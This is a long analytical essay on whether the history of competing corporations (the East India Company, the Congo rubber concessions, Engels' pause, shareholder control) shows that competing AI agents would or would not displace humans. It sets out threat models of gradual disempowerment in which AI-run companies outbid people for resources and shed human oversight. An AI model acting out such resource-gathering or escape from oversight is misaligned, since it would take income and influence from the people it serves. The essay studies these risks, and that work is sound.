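# Are competing corporations a precedent for or against AI displacing humans?

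## What is being compared, and how to test it

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person separate from its members, able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Corporations have competed with one another for centuries, and some have grown strong enough to bargain with national governments, yet people still own most things, do most of the work and make the laws. For more than a decade, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used this history to ask whether humans will keep this position if competing AI systems come to make most economic decisions. Some find the corporate record reassuring, others read it as a warning, and a few think corporations are too unlike AI for the comparison to be useful.

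### Corporations and AI agents

The law professor Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems recognise two sorts of person. A natural person is a human being. A juridical person is a non-human entity, most often a corporation, to which the law gives certain rights and duties. The term "legal person" covers both.

Separate personality means the company itself owns the factory and owes the debts. Its shareholders put in money in exchange for shares, which normally carry a claim on profits and a vote on who sits on the board of directors. The directors choose the top managers and oversee them. Limited liability caps what the shareholders can lose. If someone pays £100 for shares in a company that collapses owing £1 million, they lose the £100 but owe the creditors nothing. The company also has no natural lifespan. It remains the same company, with the same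 contracts, when shareholders sell, directors retire or staff die.

Until 1844, founding a joint-stock company in Britain required a royal charter or an Act of Parliament. The Joint Stock Companies Act then allowed anyone to register one for a fee, and limited liability came later. The science fiction writer Stross told this history to an audience of programmers in *Dude, you broke the Future!*. He also read them a definition of a corporation by Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in the late eighteenth century. Kyd described many individuals united into one body, with "perpetual succession under an artificial form", and Stross asked the audience whether that sounded like a piece of software.

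Legal theorists disagree about what a corporation is. The aggregate theory treats it as shorthand for a group of people who have agreed to act as one, the concession theory treats it as a creation of the state, and realists hold that it acquires interests of its own. If the aggregate theory is the whole truth, the history of corporations is just a history of people competing with people, so the comparison with AI requires realism to be at least partly true. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) gives some support to realism with the example of Apple firing its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. Kuipers also thinks that a large corporation fits the standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent, since it takes in information,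 has goals and acts on plans. But he adds that most of what a corporation knows is in the minds and skills of its human members.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as buying, contracting or writing code. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a startup whose founder uses agents instead of hiring a team. One gathers market data, another searches patent databases and builds a prototype, and a third forecasts revenue and prepares the investor pitch. Nobody supervises them after the first instructions. Kolt says this much is not hypothetical. He adds that the agents would next need a contract to buy private data, a licence for someone else's patent, and perhaps a lawsuit against a supplier who fails to deliver.

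AI agents are not legal persons. Chesterman points out that when a trading algorithm makes a bad deal, the law binds the user to it. So for now, competing AI agents would most naturally operate inside companies. An AI-run company is one in which AI agents make the business decisions, whoever owns it. People might own every such company and collect the profits. Or the companies might no longer have human owners, as in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which imagines an economy that endlessly mines resources to win territory with more resources, as in a strategy game.

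### What would count as displacement

Displacement means that humans lose the income, resources and influence they now use to shape what happens, whether or not any person or AI intends it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes relative from absolute displacement, and many arguments in this area go wrong because they confuse the two.

To illustrate the relative form, suppose people receive 90 of the 100 units an economy produces, and AI-run companies spend the other 10 on their own operations. The economy then grows tenfold, and people receive 180 of the 1,000 units. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90% to 18%, and with it their say over what the economy builds, which may now be mostly data centres. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a world to look prosperous on the usual measures, with people living on dividends, redistribution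 or a basic income.

In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by the usual measures. AI-run companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop supplying resource-intensive goods that only humans buy. Some things could stay cheap. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that entertainment in virtual worlds, which mainly requires computation, might be abundant while necessities are not.

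If living standards rose during two centuries of corporate competition, that is evidence against an absolute loss under similar conditions. It leaves open a relative loss, because people can grow richer while losing influence.

The comparison also depends on which humans lose. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader objected that companies today work for the benefit of their owners, and that AI-run companies would presumably send most of the surplus to shareholders too. That would concentrate power among some humans. To a person who owns no shares, this might feel much like displacement, but it is a different outcome with different remedies, and a precedent could hold for owners but fail for everyone else.

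### The argument from corporations

Put as premises, the reassuring argument runs like this:

1. Corporations are non-human, powerful and competitive.
2. They have not displaced people.
3. AI agents competing in markets would be like corporations in the respects that matter.
4. So competing AI agents need not displace people either.

The premises support only the "need not" in the conclusion, but some people go further. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage and also great good, mostly within the law. It predicts that boards will delegate to computers until machines run the world's companies, and that these machines will follow the rules of capitalism and make money by serving customers. It expects that life for humans "will just be better", with cheaper goods and more leisure. It also says the machines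 will have reason to cater to humans "at least for a while", a qualification that deserves more attention than it gets there.

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) gives a more careful version. It takes the standard argument that advanced AI would be catastrophic and replaces AI with corporations. Corporations are goal-directed, their goals differ from human goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones. They are also more capable than individuals, so by the same reasoning they should either destroy humanity quickly or gather power and resources until they control the future. Grace says that since hardly anyone believes this about corporations, the original argument proves too much.

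Grace is asking for a missing premise here, and she does not predict that AI will turn out fine. She suggests that corporations might not have ended the world because they consist of humans who can rein them in, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. Anyone who relies on such a reason, she argues, has to include it in the argument about AI and show that it applies to corporations but not to AI systems. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though far from overwhelmingly likely.

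The choice of precedent is also open to objection. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company, so a fair test of what powerful human organisations do would look at them first. This is a good objection to the claim that powerful organisations in general are safe, but a weaker one to a narrower claim about organisations that compete in markets under somebody else's laws.

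### Three replies

Stross denies that corporations have left people in place. In the same talk, given at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017 and covered by Boing Boing (2017), he spoke of "the very old, very slow AI's we call corporations". His model is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ends up converting everything within reach into them. Stross says every company has a similar underlying goal, revenue, whatever its official one. A company that earns too little goes bust or is absorbed by a bigger one. Companies usually earn revenue by making things like cars, beer or insurance policies, but sometimes they change their surroundings so that the money comes in regardless. Stross's main example is the car industry, which together with oil, road building and insurance has changed traffic law, spread suburbs across the countryside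 and, by his figure, kills about one and a quarter million people a year.

Road deaths are a terrible harm, but they are not displacement in the sense above, because the people who live among cars still earn, own and vote. Stross comes closer to describing displacement when he says that the legal environment now suits corporate persons better than human ones, since that concerns who sets the rules. He also says that corporations relied entirely on human employees for their first century and a half, but now keep each human only as long as no software does the job more efficiently. He mentions this almost in passing, though other critics treat it as central.

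Kuipers had reached a milder version five years earlier. He described a future in which humans face "subjugation" rather than extinction, like chickens or dairy cows, but he did not think it inevitable, because humans wrote the laws that corporations exist under and could in principle rewrite them. The law also allows a company to consider its workers or its community if the directors can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interest. He worried that corporations might already have enough political influence to block the rewriting.

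Several works use this idea. *The UFAI among us* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") describes companies as AI systems whose components are humans. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, extends the label "slow AI" to markets and bureaucracies, which often leave individuals powerless. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* uses the idea to challenge Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that if civilisation is already no longer organised around human flourishing, the decline they fear may have begun long before AI.

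Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks corporations differ too much from advanced AI to serve as a precedent either way. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, he grants that a corporation beats any individual at work that can be divided among many people. No lone engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. But he argues that when the work can't be divided, a corporation is only about as good as its best employee. If a company the size of Microsoft had needed to play Go in 2010, it could only have picked its strongest player, and Garry Kasparov beat a team drawn from the whole world at chess. AISafety.info similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity. An advanced AI system could also differ from a corporation in its speed, its ability to be copied and its unity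 of purpose, and it would not consist of people who might refuse to cooperate.

Yudkowsky therefore objects to both popular uses of the comparison. He argues that people who say superintelligent AI is no more dangerous than a corporation are treating anything with a precedent as harmless. He also calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable.

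This reply is narrower than it first appears. Yudkowsky is comparing corporations with a single superintelligence that may outclass every rival, whereas the reassuring argument concerns many AI agents doing business with each other, perhaps none of them much cleverer than a good manager. His objection is also conditional, since the differences matter to the extent that they affect the question being asked. Speed, for example, strongly affects whether a regulator can keep up with a company but has little to do with whether the company needs customers. So anyone who argues that AIs are too unlike corporations has to show that the difference matters for each point separately.

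Chesterman identifies one difference that seems to matter to nearly every part of the comparison. Corporations are "aggregations of humans", and people can trace their decisions to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to the people who built it. He makes this point to argue against legal personhood for AI, but it also leads to the third reply.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that the economy has served people fairly well, but argue that this has been "stable only because of the necessity of human participation". In their account, economies, cultures and states broadly produce what people want, though nothing inherent in these systems guarantees it. People influence them partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. A customer can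 buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all found the work worthwhile, and because she earns money doing work that somebody needs. If AI systems do that work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Where existing incentives already reward harm, AI systems may follow them more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, since money can buy policies that bring in more money. Eventually, humans can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

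People who find the corporate precedent reassuring count competition among the things that corporations and AI agents have in common, and take comfort from how it has gone so far. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives people out, because companies that insist on human oversight lose ground to companies that don't. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, summarized the thesis in an interview: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

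The weak part of the thesis is the word "only". Human participation may well have restrained corporations, but Grace's list contains other possible explanations, and corporations might have stayed in bounds because they were too slow or too disorganized to do otherwise. Kulveit and colleagues remark that the effect of human participation is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. That's true, but it also means the evidence has to come from reasoning and from partial cases, such as oil-rich states that depend less on their citizens.

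### Why the reason matters

A town on a river has not flooded in fifty years. That record is a good guide to the next ten years if the river is gentle, but it is no guide if a dam upstream has kept the town dry and will be removed in the spring. The record is the same in both cases, so a longer one would not help anyone tell which case the town is in. Someone would have to check whether a dam is preventing floods and whether it will stay in place.

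The corporate precedent works the same way. It carries over to AI agents if the thing that kept people in place under corporate competition will still be there. The candidates that matter most are dependences. A dependence is something that a corporation needs from people and cannot get elsewhere, which gives those people a hold on it. Labour is the obvious one; customers, owners, company law and the state are others. Three questions apply to each:

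1. Did it in fact restrain corporations?
2. Would AI agents remove it?
3. What observation would show that it had gone?

The first question is whether the person in a job constrains what the company does. Whether AI can do the job gets more news coverage, but it comes second. Suppose a country requires every company to have one human director, and a clerk at a law firm serves as the director of four hundred companies and signs whatever she is sent. Parliament then debates whether to let AI-run companies operate without a human director. One observer warns that abolishing the rule would remove the last human check, while another says that people are safe as long as the rule stays. Both assume that the clerk is a check, but she has never stopped a company from doing anything, so people are no safer with her than without her.

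Answering the first question requires evidence that people have a hold over companies. Showing that companies need people is not enough. Stross notes that a company can replace any employee with another human. It may therefore depend on workers as a class even though no single worker can make it change course. Better evidence would be cases where people withheld what a company needed and the company gave way, or places where companies needed people less and behaved worse.

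A demonstration of what an AI agent can do answers only part of the second question. Companies also have to find the agent worth using, and the law and the other parties to the deal have to accept it. Even if AI agents take over most of what a company needs from a group of people, the group may keep its leverage if the company still can't get the rest anywhere else.

The third question matters because either camp can otherwise explain away whatever happens. General prosperity can't settle it, since humans could lose relative influence even while the economy grows fast. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, an "AI share" separate from both labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. None of these is decisive alone. Labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated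 to AI, for example, so a useful observation has to be one that would be different if the dependence were still intact.

A dependence can also fail without harming anyone if another compensates for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI systems called the "A-corp", relies on this when it considers the objection that such entities would hasten human disempowerment. Part of its answer is that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such backups are independent. A government that taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income needs them less than one that lives off their taxes, and it also gains power over them. If that is right, influence over the state cannot simply replace lost influence over employers, because the state may come to need its people less during the same years.

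## What competing corporations have done to people so far

The argument that competing corporations are a reassuring precedent for AI depends on the premise that corporations have not displaced people. That looks true in Britain, where wages and lifespans rose for most of the period in which anyone could freely found a company. It looks false in Bengal, where a British company took over the province's taxes in 1765 and a famine that began four years later killed at least a million people. The premise therefore has to specify which corporations and which people it covers.

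### How old corporate competition is

Corporations are centuries old, but for most of that time few of them were competing businesses. *The corporation from the Middle Ages to intellectual monopoly capitalism* (Pagano, 2026) traces the modern company back to medieval towns, guilds, monastic orders and universities, which needed corporate status to protect their independence. States later adapted the form for their own purposes, including overseas trade.

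Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 and gave it the sole right, among her subjects, to trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Parliament allowed a rival company in 1698, but the two merged about ten years later. The Company also had foreign competitors, such as the Dutch company founded in 1602, but they fought with warships as well as competing on price, and each had its government's support.

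Competition among freely founded corporations is much more recent. In 1720, during a boom in speculative shares, Parliament banned joint-stock companies that had no charter, and it kept the ban until 1825. From 1844 companies could incorporate by registering for a fee, and from 1855 they could have limited liability. New York had let manufacturers incorporate without a special act since 1811, while France required government permission until 1867 and the north German states until 1870. Even then, many businesses remained partnerships or family firms. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) reports that British profits before 1860 came mainly from unincorporated firms, and that railways were the main business corporations before mid-century.

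The record of free corporate competition is at most about two centuries long. The chartered companies still count as evidence, because the premise is about what corporations do to people. But unlike modern companies, they had legal protection from competitors at home, and some also acted as governments.

### The East India Company in Bengal

In 1757 the East India Company's troops defeated the nawab (the Mughal governor) of Bengal at Plassey, and the Company installed a compliant successor. The Company won again at Buxar in 1764, and the next year the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the province's land revenue. The nawab kept formal charge of civil administration, so the Company had the income of a government without most of the duties. Within a few years it had raised land revenue by about 30%. It had too few trained administrators to collect the money itself,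 so it farmed out the work to contractors.

Harvests fell short in 1768 and failed again in 1769. That October, a Company official at Murshidabad, the nawab's capital, reported a great scarcity of grain, and the council in Calcutta responded by buying about 4,500 tonnes of rice for its army. In January 1770 John Cartier, the new governor, proposed cutting the land tax by about 7% in the worst districts. Ten days later he changed his mind, noting that people were still paying. After a poor spring harvest, the council raised the tax by 10% to meet its revenue target.

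The Company provided some relief by opening rice distribution centres in Murshidabad. It paid a little under half their cost, and the nawab and a few wealthy Indians paid the rest. It also told local officials to prevent grain monopolies, but many of its own employees and their Indian agents were creating them. By May people were starving across much of the province. A large proportion of the dead were spinners and weavers, who had no stores of food. In 1771 the Company's shareholders voted themselves a dividend of 12.5%. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported to London that net revenue was higher in 1771 than in 1768 because collectors had "violently kept up" the old level.

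Nobody counted the dead, but Company officials guessed at the time that a third or more of the population had died. The usual figure of ten million comes from that guess, and the Environment & Society Portal still gives it as the upper limit. But there was almost no population data outside Calcutta, and many cultivators who disappeared from their villages had moved elsewhere. The demographer Tim Dyson gives no figure of his own but thinks ten million very unlikely. The historian Rajat Datta puts the toll at about 1.2 million, which would still be about one person in twenty-five.

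Historians also disagree about how much of this was the Company's fault. Bandopadhyay (2023), in *The Bengal Famine of 1770 and State Formation in Two Spaces*, reports that most scholars think the Company neither directly caused the famine nor did much about it, but argues that neglectful and rapacious British rule did cause it. *Colonial India and the Bengal Famine*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, blames the fiscal system, which it says damaged Bengal's economy during the famine years and disrupted the distribution of relief. Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines ‘Natural’ Or ‘Manmade’?*, attributes the famine to two years of erratic rainfall and says a smallpox epidemic made it worse. Roy also warns against assuming that governments in India could have prevented famines if they had wanted to, since they had little money and knew little about how to predict or relieve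 them.

Roy's warning is a fair answer to why the Company did not feed everybody, but a weaker defence of the tax increase, because the Company didn't need statistics or railways to leave a tax unchanged. It did have an army to pay, and may have had less room to cut taxes than it now appears. But a corporation collected more money from starving people who had no means of stopping it, and that matters more here because the premise doesn't depend on who caused the drought.

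Parliament took away the East India Company's power over 85 years, from 1773 to 1858. By 1772 the Company was close to bankruptcy and asked the government for a loan. Parliament granted the loan and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which set up a governor-general and council, created a supreme court in Calcutta, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence on revenue and government. An act of 1784 created a Board of Control through which ministers could direct the Company's policy in India. In 1813 Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India, except for tea, and in 1833 it ended the Company's trading, leaving it as an administrator. In 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's Bengal army rebelled, along with much of northern India, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown.

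### The rubber companies of the Congo

The Congo Free State, which the European powers recognised in 1885, was the personal possession of King Leopold II of Belgium. The state claimed all land it considered vacant, including the forests where people gathered wild rubber, and handed large tracts to concession companies. Two of the best known, ABIR (the Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company) and the Anversoise, received theirs in 1892. The state came to hold half of ABIR's shares.

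A concession gave ABIR the exclusive right to the rubber in its territory and the power to make villagers deliver it as a tax. Its agents listed the men in each village and set each man a quota, commonly about four kilograms of dry rubber a fortnight. The agents earned commission on the rubber they collected. When a village fell short, armed sentries flogged the men, held their wives hostage, burned houses or shot people. Some sentries cut off the hands of the dead to prove they had not wasted ammunition. As the nearby vines gave out, men had to walk further to fill the same quota, which left less time for growing food.

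There was no useful census until the 1920s, so estimates of the population loss vary even more than those for Bengal, from around a million to ten million or more. Disease and hunger probably killed many more people than the sentries did. The companies share the blame with officials, who ran other rubber districts directly for the state or the king and used similar methods.

The system collapsed within about fifteen years. Missionaries reported the violence, and E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and returned carrying guns and ammunition but very little to trade. The British consul Roger Casement published a damning report in 1904, and Leopold's own commission confirmed much of it. By 1906, overharvesting had ruined most of ABIR's vines, villagers were in revolt, and the company had given its concession back to the state. Belgium took the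 Congo from Leopold in 1908.

### Why being needed did not protect them

Bengalis had no vote in Parliament in 1770, though few Britons did either. They also had no say in the Company, whose shareholders in London elected its directors. A cultivator with a grievance against the tax collector could hardly expect help from a nawab the Company had installed. In the Congo, the king who shared in the rubber profits also controlled the courts.

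But the Congo companies did need the villagers, because nobody else would collect the rubber. The East India Company also needed peasants to grow crops it could tax. David Duvenaud's remark that life can only get so bad when you're needed is therefore too comforting if taken literally. The Congo companies held families hostage because they needed the men's labour and could not trust them to supply it for the pay on offer. Being needed gives people leverage over a company only if they can refuse to work, and the Congo companies used sentries to prevent that.

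The need for workers may still have given people some protection. After the famine, the council in Calcutta regretted the loss of so many "industrious peasants and manufacturers", and as late as 1773 officials thought that Bengal's recovery depended on bringing migrants back from neighbouring territories. A ruler with no use for peasants would not have cared. But the protection was very weak, and the council expressed its regret only after the peasants had died.

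Most of the restraint on these companies came from outsiders. The East India Company came under Parliament's supervision because it ran out of money, and the concession companies lost their protection after a campaign in Britain and Belgium. The clearest exception is the rebellion of 1857. The East India Company ruled India with a mostly Indian army, and when a large part of that army rebelled, the Company lost power within about a year. The Company needed these soldiers, and they could refuse to obey because they had weapons. Even so, power passed to the Crown rather than to Indians.

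The Company's own incompetence also made it easier for Parliament to intervene in 1773. The Irvine dissertation describes the Company as a mismanaged institution that nearly bankrupted itself within a few years of taking on a province. That fits Katja Grace's suggestion that corporations may not be capable or coherent enough to take over.

Competition can keep companies in line, but it helps only people who are free to choose between the competitors. Someone who finds the corporate precedent reassuring could point out that both cases involve monopolies, and a Congolese villager indeed could not take his rubber to another buyer who paid better and kept no hostages. But enslaved people could not choose between merchants. The Royal African Company had an English monopoly on trade with West Africa, including the trade in enslaved people, until Parliament opened it to other merchants in 1698.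 After that, merchants competed for captives and customers, and English ships carried more enslaved people across the Atlantic.

The corporate form also doesn't deserve all the blame. *East India company, famine and ecological conditions in eighteenth century Bengal* cites an official count of 12 famines and four severe scarcities in Bengal between 1765 and 1858, the years of Company rule. But three of the worst Indian famines, each with more than a million deaths, came between 1876 and 1900, under Crown rule. Roy points out that mass famine then became rare well before British rule ended, so colonial rule alone can't explain the pattern either. Under both the Company and the Crown, Indians could not remove their rulers.

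### Living standards in industrial countries

In industrial countries, by contrast, people have come to live much longer and have higher incomes. Life expectancy at birth was about 41 years in England and Wales in 1841, just before free incorporation, and is about 81 in the United Kingdom today. In the United States, it rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 79 now. British output per person is roughly five times what it was in 1900. From 1840 to 1900, as corporations spread from the railways to the rest of the economy, British real wages rose by 123%, faster than output per worker, according to Allen's figures.

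Corporations did not cause all of this improvement, since much of the gain in lifespan came from clean water, sewers and vaccination, often at public expense. But the premise requires only that corporations did not displace people as they grew, and in these countries they mostly did not. Political influence even spread to more people. Only a minority of British men could vote in 1844, but all adults could by 1928.

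Wages began to keep up with output in about the 1840s, but large numbers of working men got the vote only in 1867 and 1884. So the vote can't have started the rise in wages, though it may have helped to keep it going.

### Engels' pause

The decades before the 1840s look more like a warning than any other part of this record. Allen named them "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in an 1845 book. Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from about 20% to over 40%.

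Allen explains the pause and its end with one model. New machinery made capital more valuable, so the profit rate rose. In his model, property owners supply the savings that pay for new capital, so higher profits financed more factories and machines. For several decades there was still less capital than the new technology could use, and the owners of capital took most of the gain. By the middle of the century, investment had caught up, the profit rate stopped rising and wages grew along with output. By about 1900, labour's share was back where it had started.

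*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) corrects both of Allen's figures. The 46% growth in output per worker should have been 39% on Allen's own method. The 12% growth in real wages comes from an older wage index, and Allen's own cost-of-living figures give 18%. With better estimates of national output, Crafts finds that output per worker rose by 43.9% between 1770 and 1840 and real wages by 27.1%. By 1850 the gap had nearly closed, with output per worker up 54% and real wages up 49%.

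Other wage estimates would shrink the gap further or remove it. Real wages rise by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840 in Gregory Clark's series, and by 35% in one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either. Allen argues that some of the changes in Clark's price index make it worse, and that wage growth still pauses when the index is used.

Crafts makes a more important correction to labour's share. To measure how output is divided, Crafts compares wages with the price of what the economy produces, whereas Allen had to use the price of what workers bought. The choice matters when those prices move differently. Suppose a mill worker's pay stays the same while the price of cotton cloth halves and the price of bread doesn't change. A household that spends most of its money on food hardly notices, but the mill has to sell twice as much cloth to pay the same wage.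 By Crafts's measure, labour's share fell from 61% in 1770 to about 56% in 1800 and was back to about 60% by 1860. The profit share still rose from 17% to 31%, but the matching loss fell on landowners, whose share dropped from 22% to under 9%.

The cause of the slow wage growth is also in dispute. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) attributes it to rapid population growth, which pushed wages down. Crafts similarly notes that in earlier centuries, population growth like that of 1770 to 1820 would have been expected to cut real wages by about a quarter, so a small rise was a fairly good result. If this explanation is right, the pause is weaker evidence about the effect of machines on wages than Allen thought.

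On any of these accounts, wages lagged for a few decades at most, and labour's share of income did not fall permanently. But for someone who started work in 1800, a few decades was most of a working life. The episode is a poor precedent for corporations in particular, because partnerships and family firms employed most workers. It is a better precedent for private firms competing using new machines, which is arguably closer to the question about AI agents. In Allen's account, wages recovered because the growing stock of machines raised the demand for workers. An employer who could meet that demand with more machines would not have had to raise wages.

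### Whose experience counts

The record looks better than it is if we count only the societies that did well or the corporations that still exist. Corporate capitalism looks good from Britain, where the East India Company's shareholders lived. In India, life expectancy was still only in the low twenties at the start of the twentieth century. It is now above 70, but most of that increase came after independence, so it doesn't show that Company rule was harmless. A list of today's large companies also leaves out the East India Company and ABIR, which governments eventually had to stop by taking away their territories.

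The other error is to treat "humans" as one group. Britain had 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, which created more work for weavers, and by 1820 there were 240,000. After the power loom arrived, their number fell to 43,000 by 1850. Crafts reports that their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830. Real wages in the country rose over the whole period, and new jobs raised the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. But a fifty-year-old weaver could not easily become a clerk.

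This second error can also make the record look worse than it is. The East India Company took income and political power from Bengalis, and the gains went to British shareholders, officials and, eventually, the British state. Even the worst cases show some people using a corporation to displace other people, not a corporation that worked for nobody. Although this doesn't lessen what Bengalis lost, it is evidence against the worry that humans in general will lose out.

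### The version of the premise that survives

Some corporations have displaced people. In Bengal and the Congo, corporations with the powers of a government took income, resources and influence from millions of people, and in both places many of them died.

The record does support the narrower claim that corporations have competed for roughly 180 years in Britain, and for shorter periods in other industrial countries, without displacing the population as a whole. People there could leave an employer, go to court and, increasingly, vote and strike. Most of them became much richer, although some groups lost their livelihoods and, by some estimates, wages grew more slowly than output for decades at first. This precedent can apply only to people who would keep those powers in an economy run by AI agents.

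## Whether corporations already escape human control

People in industrial countries kept the power to quit, sue and vote as corporations grew. A critic can accept that and still say that corporations escaped human control long ago, which is roughly what Charles Stross means when he calls them very old, very slow AIs. If he is right, corporations are a precedent for losing control, though the loss has so far left people in rich countries comfortable enough that few of them mind.

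The claim that corporations already escape human control mixes up three questions: whether shareholders control managers, whether any human controls the firm, and whether the public controls firms. If one man owns every share in a cigarette company and runs it himself, he controls the firm as both shareholder and manager, but the people who breathe the smoke may have no say. If a charitable foundation owns a water company, no human is a shareholder, even indirectly, but a public regulator may set its prices. There is plenty of evidence that managers ignore small investors, but it doesn't show whether companies have escaped control by people in general.

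### Do shareholders control managers?

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made this worry famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They argued that ownership had separated from control in the largest American companies, which shareholders owned but managers ran. Much of the evidence came from a survey Means had already published in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931).

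Means listed the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929, which held nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth. For each one he asked who had the actual power to choose most of the board. A small group that held at least half the shares clearly had that power. Some groups with smaller stakes kept control through a legal device, such as non-voting shares or a chain of holding companies. The Van Sweringen brothers used such a chain to control eight large railways, with assets of over $2 billion, on an investment of less than $20 million. Without such a device, Means considered a stake of about 20% usually enough for control. Where he knew of no stake above 5%, he classed the company as management-controlled.

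By this count, managers controlled 44% of the companies and 58% of their wealth. Another 21% of the companies were controlled through legal devices. Groups owning half or more of the shares controlled only 11% of the companies and 6% of the wealth.

The Pennsylvania Railroad shows how managers could control a company while owning little of it. Its largest shareholder had 0.34% of the stock, and the top twenty together had 2.7%. A small shareholder could skip the annual meeting, attend and be hopelessly outnumbered, or sign a proxy, which transferred the vote to a committee. Management picked the committee, so managers could in effect choose their own successors. Means thought the nearest parallel was the Catholic Church, where the Pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next Pope.

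Shareholders did occasionally revolt. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had a stake of only 14.5% in Standard Oil of Indiana, won over enough other shareholders to get 59% of all votes and removed the company's chairman. The same year a minority group threw out the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, whom it accused of trying to turn customers into vegetarians.

Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies he classified, and he called some of his percentages "careful guesses". In 1974 the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin reexamined the list and argued that the evidence supported a definite finding of management control for only 22% of the companies, and for under 4% of the industrial ones. Later researchers also found large shareholders in many American firms. Cheffins and Bank, two historians of corporate law, accept that the pattern was never uniform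 but still think the separation of ownership and control is a fair starting point for describing American companies. That seems about right, as long as the description doesn't rely on Means's 44% figure.

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling took a calmer view in 1976. If a founder who owns her whole company spends $100 of its money on a nicer office, she loses the full $100. If she has sold 90% of the shares, the same office costs her only $10, so she will probably spend more on offices. Buyers expect this and pay less for the shares. Jensen and Meckling called the total loss "agency costs", which they defined as the sum of what owners spend on watching the manager, what the manager spends on reassuring them, and the value that is still lost. On this account, shareholders willingly gave up control in return for being able to spread their money over many companies without running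 any of them. The theory works less well for shareholders who bought their shares under rules that later changed.

Regulators in the United States are now weakening one way that shareholders influence companies. Since 1942 a federal rule, Rule 14a-8, has required companies to print eligible shareholders' proposals in the material they send out before annual meetings. In November 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, largely stopped giving their view in disputes over which proposals a company could leave out. On 16 September 2026 the Commission proposed to abolish the rule. According to the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority, and the matter belongs to state law. Without the rule, shareholders would generally have to prepare and distribute their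 own material unless state law or the company's own documents gave them a right to use the company's, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026).

State law is moving in the same direction. Texas now lets companies that opt in refuse a shareholder proposal unless its backers hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the company, whichever is less, and solicit holders of 67% of the shares. Among American families that own stock directly, the median holding is $15,000. *Corporate Disenfranchisement* (Gramitto Ricci and Sautter 2026) argues that this is a very old pattern, in which ordinary shareholders keep formal rights but lose the practical means of using them. The paper contrasts this with the 1760s, when the East India Company's shareholders met a dozen or more times a year. But in those same years the Company took over Bengal's taxes, so active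 shareholders evidently do not protect anyone else.

ExxonMobil is their most interesting example. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1, with 0.02% of the shares, won three seats on the company's board by persuading large investors such as BlackRock and Vanguard. In September 2025 the SEC cleared the way for ExxonMobil to offer small shareholders a standing instruction to vote with the board at every future meeting. Small shareholders hold about 40% of the company and usually vote only a quarter of their shares, so their unused votes come to about 30% of the total. If most of those votes went to the board automatically, a fund like Engine No. 1 would find it much harder to win seats. The scheme is voluntary, and shareholders can leave it at any time. Gramitto Ricci and Sautter object that the company offers no equally convenient way to vote against the board.

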